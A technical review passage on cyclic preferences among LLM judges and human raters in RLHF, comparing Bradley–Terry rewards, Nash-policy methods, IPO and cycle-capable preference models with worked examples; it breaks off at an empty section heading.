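The researchers also tried judging each pair with a single call, with the order chosen at random. The rates they report imply that about 10% of instructions then had a violation in the group of similar models. Noise alone could produce about that many. Swapping the order changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdict on about 40% of pairs. Two verdicts on such a pair, each with a random order, differ half the time, so repeated judgments would disagree on about 20% of all pairs. Halving that, by the rule of thumb, gives 10%, the same as the observed rate. The rule is rough, but it suggests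 that few of the violations reflect real cycles.

Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't fully explain the cycles, and suggest that the judge also switches between criteria when responses are similar. Their best evidence is that asking the judge to reason before answering made its verdicts more stable when the responses were swapped, but raised the number of cycles from 23 to 47. This increase may instead come from averaging the verdicts from the two orders. A judge that has just written out an argument tends to be nearly certain of its conclusion. If it reaches opposite conclusions in the two orders, the average is almost exactly 50%, and a negligible difference decides the winner. All but one of the 47 cycles were again on instructions where the order had changed a verdict.

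### No cycles among 20 models

Xu and colleagues also averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all 805 instructions and compared 20 models in pairs. They found no cycle among the 1,140 triples of models. With one call per pair and a random order, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. The cycle was absent from the averages over four calls, as one would expect of noise.

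They nevertheless describe the model-level preferences as "softly" intransitive. GPT-4-Turbo as a contestant won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. From these rates, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. This is a small violation of additive log-odds, and the preferences are still transitive in the sense needed for a scalar score to rank the models correctly.

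The choice of baseline does affect leaderboards. When the researchers ranked the 20 models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. The rankings differed even though there were no cycles at this level. Win rates against different opponents can produce different rankings when log-odds aren't additive, or when models are so close that small fluctuations reorder them.

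### Two more sets of judges

Jahan and colleagues had three models judge each pair of long answers three times and took each model's majority verdict. GPT-4o violated transitivity 4.7% of the time, Llama-4-Scout 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 15.3%. They don't report how many triples they tested, so we can't tell how precise these rates are. Swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-4o's accuracy by half a point and that of the other two by almost two points. This is consistent with position bias contributing to the violations, but three judges are too few to establish this.

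The rates may also be too high to compare with others. Jahan and colleagues classify some triples as "not testable". If a judge picks B over A and B over C, its preferences are transitive whichever way it decides between A and C, and they seem to leave such triples out. This removes many consistent triples but no cycles, so a judge that chose at random could produce cycles in as many as 50% of the remaining triples. B sits between A and C in only a third of consistent rankings, so if the reported rates cover just those triples plus the cycles, the rates among all triples would be only 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7%.

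*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes topological consensus rewards (TCR), a method that deletes verdicts to break cycles before training. The paper also measures how often newer judges produce cycles on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one good response and three worse ones for each prompt. The judge compares all six pairs of responses and may declare ties, which are left out of the search for cycles. GPT-5.2 produced at least one cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%.

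These rates are per prompt, not per triple, and each prompt's four responses contain four triples. A judge that flipped a coin for every comparison would therefore produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, or about 53% if 8% of pairs were ties, the average here. That baseline is easy to beat because the good response should win its three comparisons. A fairer baseline is a judge that always picks the good response and flips coins among the three worse ones. It would produce a cycle on 25% of prompts, or about 15% if all the ties fell among the worse responses. The real judges' rates are well below that too, which means their rankings are stable even among the worse responses.

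The wording of the judge's instructions greatly affects the cycle rate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B two nearly identical prompts, first telling it to find a winner whenever possible and then telling it to declare a tie if it had any doubt. The cycle rate was 5.7% with the first prompt and 2.3% with the second. Some drop was inevitable, because fewer verdicts leave fewer chances for a cycle, but the result still suggests that many cycles include pairs on which the judge has no firm view. Xu and colleagues count contradictions that involve ties, and they found that allowing ties raised the number of violations from 47 to 92 when the judge reasoned first. This doesn't conflict with the other result, because Liu, Zhang and colleagues ignore those contradictions.

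### The rates on a common scale

With these corrections, the measurements are closer to each other than they first appear:

| Study and judges | Reported rate | What the rate counts | Coin-flip baseline | Approximate share of triples with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | triples, including contradictions with ties | 52% | 0.25–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% | triples, including contradictions with ties | 52% | 0.25–2.0% |
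| Jahan and colleagues, three judges | 4.7–15.3% | triples, perhaps only "testable" ones | 25–50% | 1.6–5.7%, or as reported |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues, several judges | 5.0–8.2% | prompts with four responses | about 53% | 1.3–4.1% |

The last column for Liu, Zhang and colleagues is based on the fact that when four responses contain a cycle, one or two of their four triples are cyclic. The 52% baseline assumes that wins, ties and losses are equally likely.

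A judge can be wrong even when its preferences contain few cycles. With one of its judging prompts, Qwen3-32B preferred a worse response to the good one in 14% of comparisons. If these mistakes had been random, and the judge had ranked the three worse responses consistently, about a quarter of prompts would have contained a cycle, but only 6.7% did. The mistakes therefore cluster on some prompts, where the judge ranks the good response below several worse ones without creating a cycle. A scalar reward model could easily learn this ranking, which would make the trained policy worse.

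Cycles could be more common during training. The judge then usually compares several responses from the same model, which tend to be closer in quality than responses from different models or a mix of good and bad ones. Xu and colleagues found the most cycles with GPT-4-Turbo in that situation. But cycles among responses of similar quality are likely to have win rates close to 50%, and such cycles matter least for the trained policy.

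### Are the cycles errors?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe cycles as a sign of random error. They assume that every set of responses has a true ranking, and that each verdict agrees with it with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half. A cycle must then contain at least one wrong verdict. They estimate that a verdict that reverses two responses far apart in the ranking takes part in roughly $p/(1-p)$ times as many cycles as a correct verdict, or four times as many when $p$ is 80%. In their simulations with 8 to 12 responses, 85% of the verdicts that their method removes are wrong.

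Neither the model nor the simulations can show that a real judge's cycles are errors, because both assume a true ranking, which leaves error as the only possible cause of a cycle. In an appendix, the paper lists as a condition that cycles come mainly from noise, and acknowledges that a judge may have genuinely intransitive preferences when responses are good in different ways.

The assumption is at least compatible with the measured rates. A judge that had a true ranking and slipped at random on 2% to 3% of pairs would produce a cycle on roughly 5% to 8% of prompts with four responses. But a judge that never slipped and had real cycles in a few percent of triples would produce the same figure. (The simulations assume far more noise, with error rates of 10% to 30%. Even at 10%, a quarter of prompts with four responses would have a cycle, at least three times what the researchers measured.)

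Their one piece of evidence from outside the model is that training after deleting a random verdict from each cycle produced a slightly better policy than training after reversing one (51.6% against 51.0% on the benchmark Arena-Hard). They take this as a sign that the judge was uncertain about these pairs rather than firmly mistaken. But scores varied by about one point between training runs, so the difference is weak evidence.

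### Are they the product of bad training data?

Yu and colleagues blame non-transitive judgments on the data used to train judges. They report 67.96% "non-transitivity" for Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba. This is the share of responses that belong to a group in which one can get from any response to any other by following the judge's preferences, not the share of preferences that are cyclic. Ties count as links in both directions, and the researchers record a tie whenever swapping the order of two responses changes the verdict.

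This measure can be very high without any cycles. For example, a judge might rank 14 responses consistently but be unable to separate neighbours in the ranking. It would call the best and second-best a tie, the second and third a tie, and so on, and decide every other pair correctly. The ties would connect all 14 responses into one group, so the judge would score 100% without producing a cycle. The 67.96% is therefore better evidence of how often the judge's verdict depended on order than of how often its preferences formed cycles.

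To test their explanation, Yu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Max compare responses, then ranked the responses within each group connected by cycles by their number of wins. They discarded the verdicts that contradicted this ranking, about 20% of the data. They then trained two judges from the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on the full data and one on the cleaned data. Non-transitivity was 64.28% for the first judge and 50.50% for the second, and the second agreed with human annotators more often, by 0.6 percentage points.

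A judge trained on consistent examples would be expected to become more consistent, so the small change in the judge's agreement with humans is more informative. Removing a fifth of the data might have improved agreement more if the discarded verdicts had mostly been mistakes, and should have reduced it if they had captured real human preferences. The most natural reading is that the discarded verdicts were close calls on which people would also have disagreed.

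### Are they several consistent rankings at once?

The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose is the most developed alternative to random error. In each of four tasks, the models compared every pair among 50 items. One task used the runaway-car dilemmas, and another asked which joke is funnier. The other two, which have correct answers, asked which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The models saw each pair many times, in both orders and under four wordings.

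To test for a single ranking, the researchers ranked the items by average win rate and fitted the curve that best predicts the chance of a win from the gap between two items. The curve can have any shape as long as a larger gap never lowers the chance. They then simulated choices from the curve and checked whether the real choices violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones. The real choices did for nearly every model and task, even when the researchers looked at one prompt wording and one order of the two items at a time. Position bias and differences between prompts are therefore not enough to explain the pattern.

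The researchers then fitted mixtures of up to five rankings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and used them to predict held-out pairs. In most cases the mixture predicted at least as well as a single set of scores, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

That is decent evidence against the idea that a judge's inconsistency is uniform noise around one ranking, but weaker evidence that models hold several coherent sets of preferences. On moral dilemmas, the fitted mixture gives Google's Gemma 4 31B a single ranking and gpt-oss-20b almost four, yet Gemma 4 violates strong stochastic transitivity by a wider margin. So something other than a mixture must cause Gemma 4's violations, such as noise that is larger for some pairs than for others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't separate a mixture from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

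The factual tasks also raise a problem for the idea. DeepSeek-R1 14B, a small reasoning model, seems to have three rankings of American cities by population. Two of them put Denver third, nearly level with New York, while its main ranking puts Denver 41st. Denver is actually the 19th largest city, so these are factual errors rather than differences in values. The researchers describe this as structured confusion, in which the model repeatedly makes the same mistake about the same item, but not every time. A judge that is confused in this way about a fact in a response could produce cycles that repeated comparisons wouldn't average out and that reflect nothing a user would want.

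It's unclear how much this carries over to judging responses. Jokes and city names are much shorter than typical responses, and the researchers chose the 50 items without regard to whether they would be close in quality. The results also don't give a cycle rate, because the test is for strong stochastic transitivity.

As with the professor and her three buildings, a scalar reward can't reproduce a judge's cycle, whether it comes from a mixture of rankings or from a single intransitive preference. The distinction between these two sources therefore matters less for training than one might think. Cycles caused by random slips are different, and we would need many more judgments of the same cyclic triples to tell them apart from real cycles.

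## What does a scalar reward do to the policy when preferences are cyclic?

A scalar reward turns a preference cycle into a ranking, and training then pushes the policy toward the top-ranked response, even though raters prefer some other response to it more than half the time. The harm depends mostly on how lopsided the cycle is and on which pairs the raters compared.

### One cycle, worked through

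Suppose people prefer response A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. These are true majority preferences, so collecting more votes would not remove the cycle.

If raters compare all three pairs equally often, A wins 65% of its comparisons, C wins 50% and B wins 35%. A Bradley–Terry fit has to match those totals, which gives scores of about 0.42 for A, 0 for C and −0.42 for B. These scores imply that A beats C 60% of the time and C beats B 60% of the time, both the reverse of the raters' majority preferences.

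If we train a policy on these scores, with a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the best policy gives each response with probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$, where $r$ is the response's score. A score gap of 0.42 then becomes odds of about 65 to 1. The trained policy answers A about 98% of the time, and a policy that always answers C beats it 60% of the time.

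The Nash policy answers A one time in six, B one time in six and C two times in three. Against that mixture, every response wins exactly half its contests. For example, A wins $\tfrac16 \times 50\% + \tfrac16 \times 90\% + \tfrac23 \times 40\% = 50\%$. With the KL penalties that Munos and colleagues add, at a weight of 0.1, the Nash policy answers A 39%, B 13% and C 48% of the time. Here is how often each policy wins:

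| Policy | Against always A | Against always B | Against always C | Against an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 50% | 89% | 40% | 60% |
| Nash, no penalty | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nash, penalty weight 0.1 | 50% | 61% | 47% | 53% |
| Even mixture of A, B and C | 40% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The policy trained on the scalar reward wins 40% of the time against its best rival, while the Nash policy wins 50% against its own. This is the only column in which the Nash policy does better. The two policies tie head to head, and the policy trained on the scalar reward wins more often against the even mixture, which is the reference policy here. An evaluation that reports a win rate against one fixed opponent could therefore favour the scalar reward even though the preferences are cyclic. The Nash policy limits its losses to the worst-case opponent by giving up some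 wins against weak ones.

The scalar reward also doesn't pick a bad response, since no single response has a better worst-case win rate than A. Always answering C loses to B 60% of the time, and always answering B loses to A 90% of the time. Only a policy that randomizes can gain the ten points needed to win at least half the time against every rival. The Nash policy does this, but it answers B one time in six, even though nine in ten people prefer A to B.

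A stronger KL penalty makes the scalar policy randomize too. With a penalty weight of 0.7, the policy answers A 54% of the time, C 30% and B 16%, and no rival beats it more than 54% of the time. Much of the damage in this example comes from optimizing hard against scores that are only roughly right.

### Which pairs the raters compare

The ranking of A, C, B depends on having equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. If raters never compare A with B, the remaining data contain no cycle. The fit reproduces them perfectly and puts B first, because B beats C and C beats A. Leaving out each pair in turn puts each of the three responses on top:

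| Pairs compared | Ranking by score | Best rival of the top response | Top response's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | A, C, B | C | 40% |
| All but A–B | B, C, A | A | 10% |
| All but B–C | C, A, B | B | 40% |
| All but A–C | A, B, C | C | 40% |

The missing comparison between A and B does more harm than the cycle does in balanced data. B also comes first if raters compare A with B in less than a ninth of all comparisons and the other two pairs share the rest equally.

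Munos and colleagues explain this dependence with a general result. Suppose that the two responses in each comparison come independently from some policy $\mu$. With unlimited data, the fitted scores then satisfy, for every response $y$ that $\mu$ can produce,

$$P_{\text{BT}}(y \succ \mu) = P(y \succ \mu),$$

where $P_{\text{BT}}$ is the win rate that the scores imply. So the fit gets each response's average win rate against $\mu$ right, though it can get individual pairs wrong. It follows that whenever preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, some change in the sampling policy changes the gaps between scores. This applies to transitive preferences as well as to cycles.

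In the worked example, samples from the Nash policy would give all three responses the same score, because each response wins exactly half the time against that policy. Samples from the policy that answers A 98% of the time would give C the highest score.

With enough data on every pair, a pairwise preference model is essentially independent of the sampling policy, which Munos and colleagues count as an advantage. But if the training data has no comparisons of A with B, the model has to extrapolate. If it does so as Bradley–Terry would, from the other two pairs, it predicts that B beats A 69% of the time. The Nash policy then always answers B, the same mistake the scalar reward makes.

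### What happens over several rounds

Developers often repeat the process, collecting new comparisons of responses from the latest policy. With cyclic preferences, this can send the policy around the loop. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study this for Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't fit scores. IPO maximizes the policy's win rate against the sampling policy $\mu$, minus the KL penalty. Its solution is

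$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

If each update is too aggressive and most new samples come from the current policy, the policy can provably oscillate indefinitely under cyclic preferences. The same settings can make the policy collapse onto extreme solutions when preferences are strongly transitive.

In the worked example, with the uniform reference policy, $\beta$ at 0.05, and equal sampling at the start, the policy oscillates and never settles. After one round, it answers A 87% of the time. In the next round, raters mostly see responses compared with A, which C beats, so the policy switches to C (86%). Then B becomes the most common answer (55%), and after the fourth round the policy is back to A (95%). With $\beta$ at 0.1, the swings gradually shrink, and the policy converges to the penalized Nash policy in the first table.

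If a policy keeps switching between the same few answers over successive rounds of training, that is some evidence of a cycle. A developer who trains for only one round would not see this pattern, even if the preferences were cyclic.

### Cycles that cost nothing

When every step of a three-way cycle has the same win rate and raters compare all pairs equally often, the three responses get equal reward scores. Training on equal scores leaves the policy at the reference policy. If the reference policy is uniform over the three responses, it is already the Nash policy, so the scalar reward does no harm in this case.

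Nearly symmetric cycles are almost as harmless. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle with win rates of about two thirds. They point out that a tiny change in the groups' sizes makes the reward-maximizing policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the Nash policy barely changes. This is true without a KL penalty, but if one group is a percentage point smaller than a third, the highest score exceeds the middle one by only about 0.01, so with a uniform reference policy and a KL weight of 0.1, the favoured response rises only from 33% to 37%.

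Cycles also do no harm if they occur among responses that the policy shouldn't give anyway. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no exact ties, any set of responses splits into ranked tiers in a unique way. Each tier is either a single response or a cycle, and a majority prefers each response to every response in the tiers below. The Nash policy gives only responses from the top tier, so if that tier is a single response (the Condorcet winner), any cycles below it are harmless.

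In the opening section's example, a fourth response narrowly beats each of three responses that form a cycle. The scalar reward also ranks the fourth response first, but the scores are so close that, with a weight of 0.1, the policy gives it only about 41% of the time. Even so, a policy that always gave it would beat this one just 51% of the time.

Policies can also form a cycle when the responses don't. Munos and colleagues show this with a version of a classic puzzle about dice. There are nine possible responses, numbered 1 to 9, and everyone always prefers the higher number. Three policies each choose at random from three of them:

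- The first gives 2, 4 or 9.
- The second gives 1, 6 or 8.
- The third gives 3, 5 or 7.

The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible match-ups, the second beats the third in five, and the third beats the first in five. Yet nobody disagrees about any pair of responses, and a scalar reward represents these preferences without error. A policy that is free to choose any response should answer 9. The cycle matters only to someone who has to choose among the three policies as they are, such as three finished models. This example is another reason a cycle among models on a leaderboard is poor evidence of a cycle among responses.

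### The same loss without a cycle

A scalar reward can miss a Condorcet winner even when there is no cycle, as in the 55% and 95% example. In another example, from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three responses X > Y > Z, and the other three rank them Z > X > Y. Z is the Condorcet winner because it beats both X and Y 60% of the time. But X beats Y 100% of the time and Z 40% of the time, so X wins 70% of its comparisons overall while Z wins 60%, and Bradley–Terry ranks X first. A policy that always answers X loses to Z 60% of the time, the same loss as in the worked example.

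This case has a different remedy, though, because one response beats every other. A developer could train the policy to give that response without randomizing, and would need only a better way to turn votes into scores.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice if it can fail like this. Their answer is that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. They prove that if exactly one labeler judges each pair of responses, the scores rank the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduce the whole majority order whenever the majorities are transitive. With one vote per pair, each win rate in the data is 0% or 100%, so the response with the highest average win rate is the one with the most wins. Nothing can have more wins than a response that never loses. (Strictly, no finite score is best for such a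 response. Its score keeps growing for as long as training continues.)

The weakness of this explanation is that a "majority" in the theorem is a single recorded vote. The theorem guarantees only that the scores respect the votes in the dataset, which may not match what most people prefer. If we pick one of the five raters above at random for each pair, Z wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time, X wins both of its own 40% of the time, and the votes form a cycle in the remaining 24%. So X is the recorded winner more often than Z, even though most people prefer Z.

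A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand similar prompts each have one vote per pair, the model will tend to average over them, as if one prompt had a thousand votes. Then the average win rate decides the ranking again, and X comes first. Collecting one label per pair therefore probably doesn't protect majorities in the way Xiao and colleagues suggest.

Their other proposal, which is more useful, is for developers to replace several raters' votes on the same pair with a single majority verdict before fitting the scores. The fit then ranks responses by the number of rivals they beat, a voting method known as the Copeland rule. This puts Z first in the example with five raters. It doesn't fix the worked cycle, where each response beats exactly one rival, so all three scores are equal. With a uniform reference policy, the result is the even mixture in the first table.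 This mixture also wins only 40% of the time against its best rival, which is now A instead of C.

Chen and colleagues show that IPO, which has no scores to fit, has a similar problem. No single sampling policy makes it give the Condorcet winner the highest probability for every set of preferences that has one, but for any particular such set, some sampling policy does. More generally, some sampling policy makes IPO rank every response in the top tier above every response outside it. In the example with five raters, IPO favours Z if Z makes up more than 60% of the sampled responses and X and Y split the rest equally.

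That is a little circular, because a developer would need to know the best response in order to sample it so often. Chen and colleagues reply that people and well-trained models already produce good responses more often than bad ones. They leave the question of how to find the right sampling policy when preferences are unknown to future work. They also prove that, for a class of transitive preferences, sampling good responses more often widens the gaps between them in the trained policy, which makes its answers less varied.

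IPO reproduces the full preference order under any sampling policy if the preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chen and colleagues construct preferences that satisfy only weak stochastic transitivity, for which no sampling policy makes IPO reproduce the full order. Chawla and colleagues found that language models violated strong stochastic transitivity in nearly every test. It seems that much of the distortion people attribute to cycles could arise in preferences that are transitive only in the weak sense.

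### Do cycles become inevitable as responses multiply?

A cycle does harm only if no Condorcet winner sits above it, so the chance that there is no such winner matters more than the chance of a cycle. Liu and colleagues have a theorem about this as well. It uses the same model as their theorem on cycles, in which at least three raters draw random rankings based on weights within fixed bounds. With $m$ raters and $n$ responses, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, like

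$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}.$$

This is $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three raters and $n^{-2/3}$ with five. The result holds even if a minority of the raters have arbitrary rankings. Since a language model can write an enormous number of responses, Liu and colleagues conclude that the Nash policy will almost always randomize.

The simplest case, in which all weights are equal and so every ranking is equally likely, clearly doesn't fit real raters. Two such raters would agree on half of all pairs, whereas Yu and colleagues cite 65.7% agreement between human annotators on open-ended tasks. Election data also contradict this assumption. With three options and a very large number of voters, uniformly random rankings leave no Condorcet winner 8.8% of the time. At that rate, about 22 of the 253 elections that Barbaro and Kurella studied would have no Condorcet winner, and more if voters had more options,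 but they found only one such election.

Unequal weights fit the 65.7% agreement rate better. Raters would agree that often if the typical pair split them 78 to 22, which weights in a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 would produce. But with unequal weights, as the opening section explained, the cycles arise from the small size of the panel and are absent from the population's preferences. A developer who wants to please users in general has little reason to reproduce cycles that appear by chance in a three-person panel.

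The bounds on the weights are also hard to accept when $n$ is large. If no response has more than ten times the weight of another, at least one rater in eleven prefers the worst response to the best. But most of the text a language model could write in reply to a prompt is gibberish, and far fewer than one rater in eleven would choose it over a good answer. Chen and colleagues consider a case that seems more realistic, in which a small group of good responses compete with each other and a long tail of responses loses to all of them. Adding more gibberish to the tail doesn't add any responses that compete with the best one.

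There may still be many good responses, but a lot of them will be near-copies of each other, and preferences between near-copies are too close to 50–50 for cycles among them to matter much. Nobody seems to have tested the random-ranking model on real people's complete rankings of language model responses, which would settle this most directly.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis differs from practice, where labelers usually rank only a few responses and developers stop training long before the policy collapses onto one answer. Their theorem shows that cycles at the top are possible under simple assumptions, but it gives little indication of how often users' preferences contain them.

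### Average satisfaction instead of win rates

Win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose 60% of users find response X slightly more useful than Y (0.5 against 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1), while the other 40% find Y perfect (1) and X useless (0). Y is more than twice as useful on average, at 0.64 against 0.30. But if users choose reliably enough, X wins most of the votes. Two responses can't form a cycle, and a scalar reward and a Nash policy would both favour X.

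Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, preferring $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\kappa\,[u(x) - u(y)]\big).$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how reliably users pick the response they find more useful. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio, over all populations of users, of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. A distortion of 2 means that the trained policy can have as little as half the best achievable average utility.

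They prove that if each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

for some population. With $\kappa = 5$, a user picks a perfect response over a useless one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. The votes don't contain enough information to do better.

The Nash policy matches this bound. Without a KL constraint to keep the policy close to a reference policy, the distortion of RLHF and DPO is at least about $\kappa$, twice the bound, and at most of order $\kappa^2$. With the constraint, the Nash policy keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $\kappa$. It can even be unbounded if developers don't choose the two responses in each pair independently.

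This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for the Nash policy. It doesn't rely on cycles, because the losses come from disagreement between users, which a single set of scores summarizes badly. But Gölz and colleagues treat one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons for their main results. They also compare worst cases, so their bounds don't show how far apart the methods would be for a typical group of users. In the worked example, many different populations would produce the same three win rates, so we can't tell which policy gives the higher average utility.

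### Do people want a random answer?

When no Condorcet winner exists, the Nash policy's advantage comes from randomizing, so it matters whether users would welcome randomized answers. Liu and colleagues argue that randomizing preserves minority preferences, especially on questions of opinion, where giving everyone the same answer suppresses other views. Munos and colleagues likewise think an even mixture of answers suits three equally large groups better than always giving the answer that one group prefers.

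The Nash policy randomizes only when the top tier is a cycle. In a more ordinary disagreement, such as a 60–40 split between two answers, it always gives the majority's answer. Xiao and colleagues think this is unfair to the minority and that the policy should give the two answers 60% and 40% of the time. They call this preference matching, and prove that a policy can match every pair only if the Bradley–Terry model holds. When it does, RLHF with a scalar reward, a uniform reference policy and a KL weight of 1 produces exactly the 60–40 mixture. So someone who wants the policy to reflect a split in opinion doesn't need the Nash policy, and should avoid it when there are only two answers.

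Even inside a cycle, a response that wins more comparisons can get a lower Nash probability. In a three-way cycle, each response's share is proportional to the margin of victory between the other two. In the worked example, A beats B 90% of the time, so C gets two thirds even though it wins only half its own comparisons, while A wins 65% of its comparisons and gets one sixth. If A beat B every time, A's share would fall to one seventh. These shares make sense as protection against an opponent, but they are hard to defend as a fair division between groups of users. Liu and colleagues also give an example with four responses, all in one cycle at the top, in which the Nash policy never produces the fourth.

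Whether users want varied answers probably depends on the question. They may like variety when they ask for a joke or a name for a cat, but someone who asks about a drug interaction wants the best answer every time, and would be disturbed to learn that a colleague asking the same question got a different answer by chance. No study seems to have offered users a choice between a policy that randomizes among the answers in a cycle and one that always gives the same contested answer.

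When the cycle comes from groups with different tastes, a third option is to find out which group the user belongs to. If each group's preferences are consistent, a separate scalar reward can represent each group, and the policy can give each user the response their group prefers.

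## Do models that can represent cycles predict real preferences better?

A preference model that can represent cycles is worth its extra complexity only if it predicts people's choices better than a scalar reward model. Two such models, GPM and HRC, score slightly higher than scalar models on standard benchmarks, usually by one or two percentage points. But those benchmarks contain no cycles, so the gains are weak evidence that real preferences are cyclic. Both models beat scalar models by much more on datasets that researchers built to contain cycles, but those results show only that the models can represent cycles.

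### Three designs

The most direct design for representing cycles is a model that takes both responses as input at once. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from 2023, PairRM. It joins the prompt and the two responses into one text, from which a language model with an extra output layer predicts the winner. The model makes a separate prediction for each pair, so its predictions for three responses can form a cycle.

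One drawback of pairwise models is that the order of the responses affects the prediction. Developers shuffle the order during training, but Zhang and colleagues say the output remains highly asymmetric. The model might give A a 60% chance of beating B in one order and B a 55% chance of beating A in the other, although the two should add up to 100%. Averaging over both orders fixes this but doubles the number of readings. Comparing every pair among five responses then takes 20 readings, while a scalar model needs five.

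Zhang and colleagues designed the General Preference Model (GPM) to represent cycles while reading each response only once. GPM turns each response into a vector, a short list of numbers. With two numbers per response, the log-odds that A beats B are

$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \begin{pmatrix} a_1 & a_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} b_1 \\ b_2 \end{pmatrix} = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

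The matrix in the middle is skew-symmetric, so swapping A and B only flips the sign of the result. The two win probabilities therefore always sum to one.

To get a cycle, place three vectors of length one at equal angles around a circle: $A = (1, 0)$, $B = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $C = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
A \text{ over } B:&\quad 1 \times 0.87 - 0 \times (-0.5) = 0.87,\\
B \text{ over } C:&\quad (-0.5) \times (-0.87) - 0.87 \times (-0.5) = 0.87,\\
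C \text{ over } A:&\quad (-0.5) \times 0 - (-0.87) \times 1 = 0.87.
\end{aligned}$$

Log-odds of 0.87 mean that each response beats the next 70% of the time. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. The full GPM uses up to four such pairs per response, weights each pair's contribution according to the prompt, and adds them up.

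A GPM with two numbers per response can't represent some preference patterns, such as three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. This follows from a result by Bertrand and colleagues, who studied the same formula as a model of games between players. They proved that, apart from borderline cases, either a single cycle includes all the players or there is no cycle.

Huang and colleagues designed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) for this pattern. HRC adds a GPM term to an ordinary difference in scores:

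$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = r(A) - r(B) + \mathbf{a}^\top W\, \mathbf{b},$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are the two responses' vectors and $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix. The vectors have length one, which limits the size of the second term, so a response with a high enough score beats every member of a cycle.

GPM can also represent this pattern with four numbers per response, using one pair for the cycle and the other for the dominant response. Huang and colleagues claim that, for some cycles, GPM cannot represent a response that beats every member, however many numbers it uses. But their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, and their own four-number construction represents the same cycle, at any length, with a dominant response added. HRC's advantage over GPM, if it has one, is probably that it learns such patterns more easily.

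### Planted cycles

To test whether GPM can learn cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets of 216 to 363 items each from UltraFeedback. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for responses to the same prompt that would form a cycle if the deciding quality varied between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty.

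Both kinds of model were trained from Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and tested on other comparisons from the same data. GPM got every comparison right in all four datasets. The scalar model got 50.0% right in one and between 61.6% and 62.9% in the others.

A ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so a scalar model can get up to 67% on cyclic preferences. This limit would be the same for any data with these labels. Zhang and colleagues inaccurately describe the scalar model's performance on these preferences as random guessing.

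The experiment shows that GPM can learn cycles from data that contain them, but the researchers created these cycles by changing which quality decided each comparison. If the models had been told which quality applied, a separate score for each quality would have been enough to predict the preferences.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that cycles can arise under fixed criteria. Their main example has three responses to a request for the history of an arts center in Mississippi. They suggest why some evaluators might prefer A to B, others B to C, and others C to A, but they collected no votes. The responses' ratings on four qualities give little reason to expect a majority cycle. C's ratings total 17 points, A's 14 and B's 13. For the cycle to occur, most evaluators would have to prefer B to C, even though B is rated higher than C only on truthfulness.

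Huang and colleagues created a cyclic preference among three responses and added a fourth that was better on all the qualities they used. The models first learned to pick the dominant response, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC learned to pick the dominant response sooner than a GPM with four numbers and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers never learned the cycle, as the result from Bertrand and colleagues predicts. A scalar model could get five of the six comparisons in each group right, or 83%, because it can get all three comparisons with the dominant response right and two of the three in the cycle.

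### Results on ordinary benchmarks

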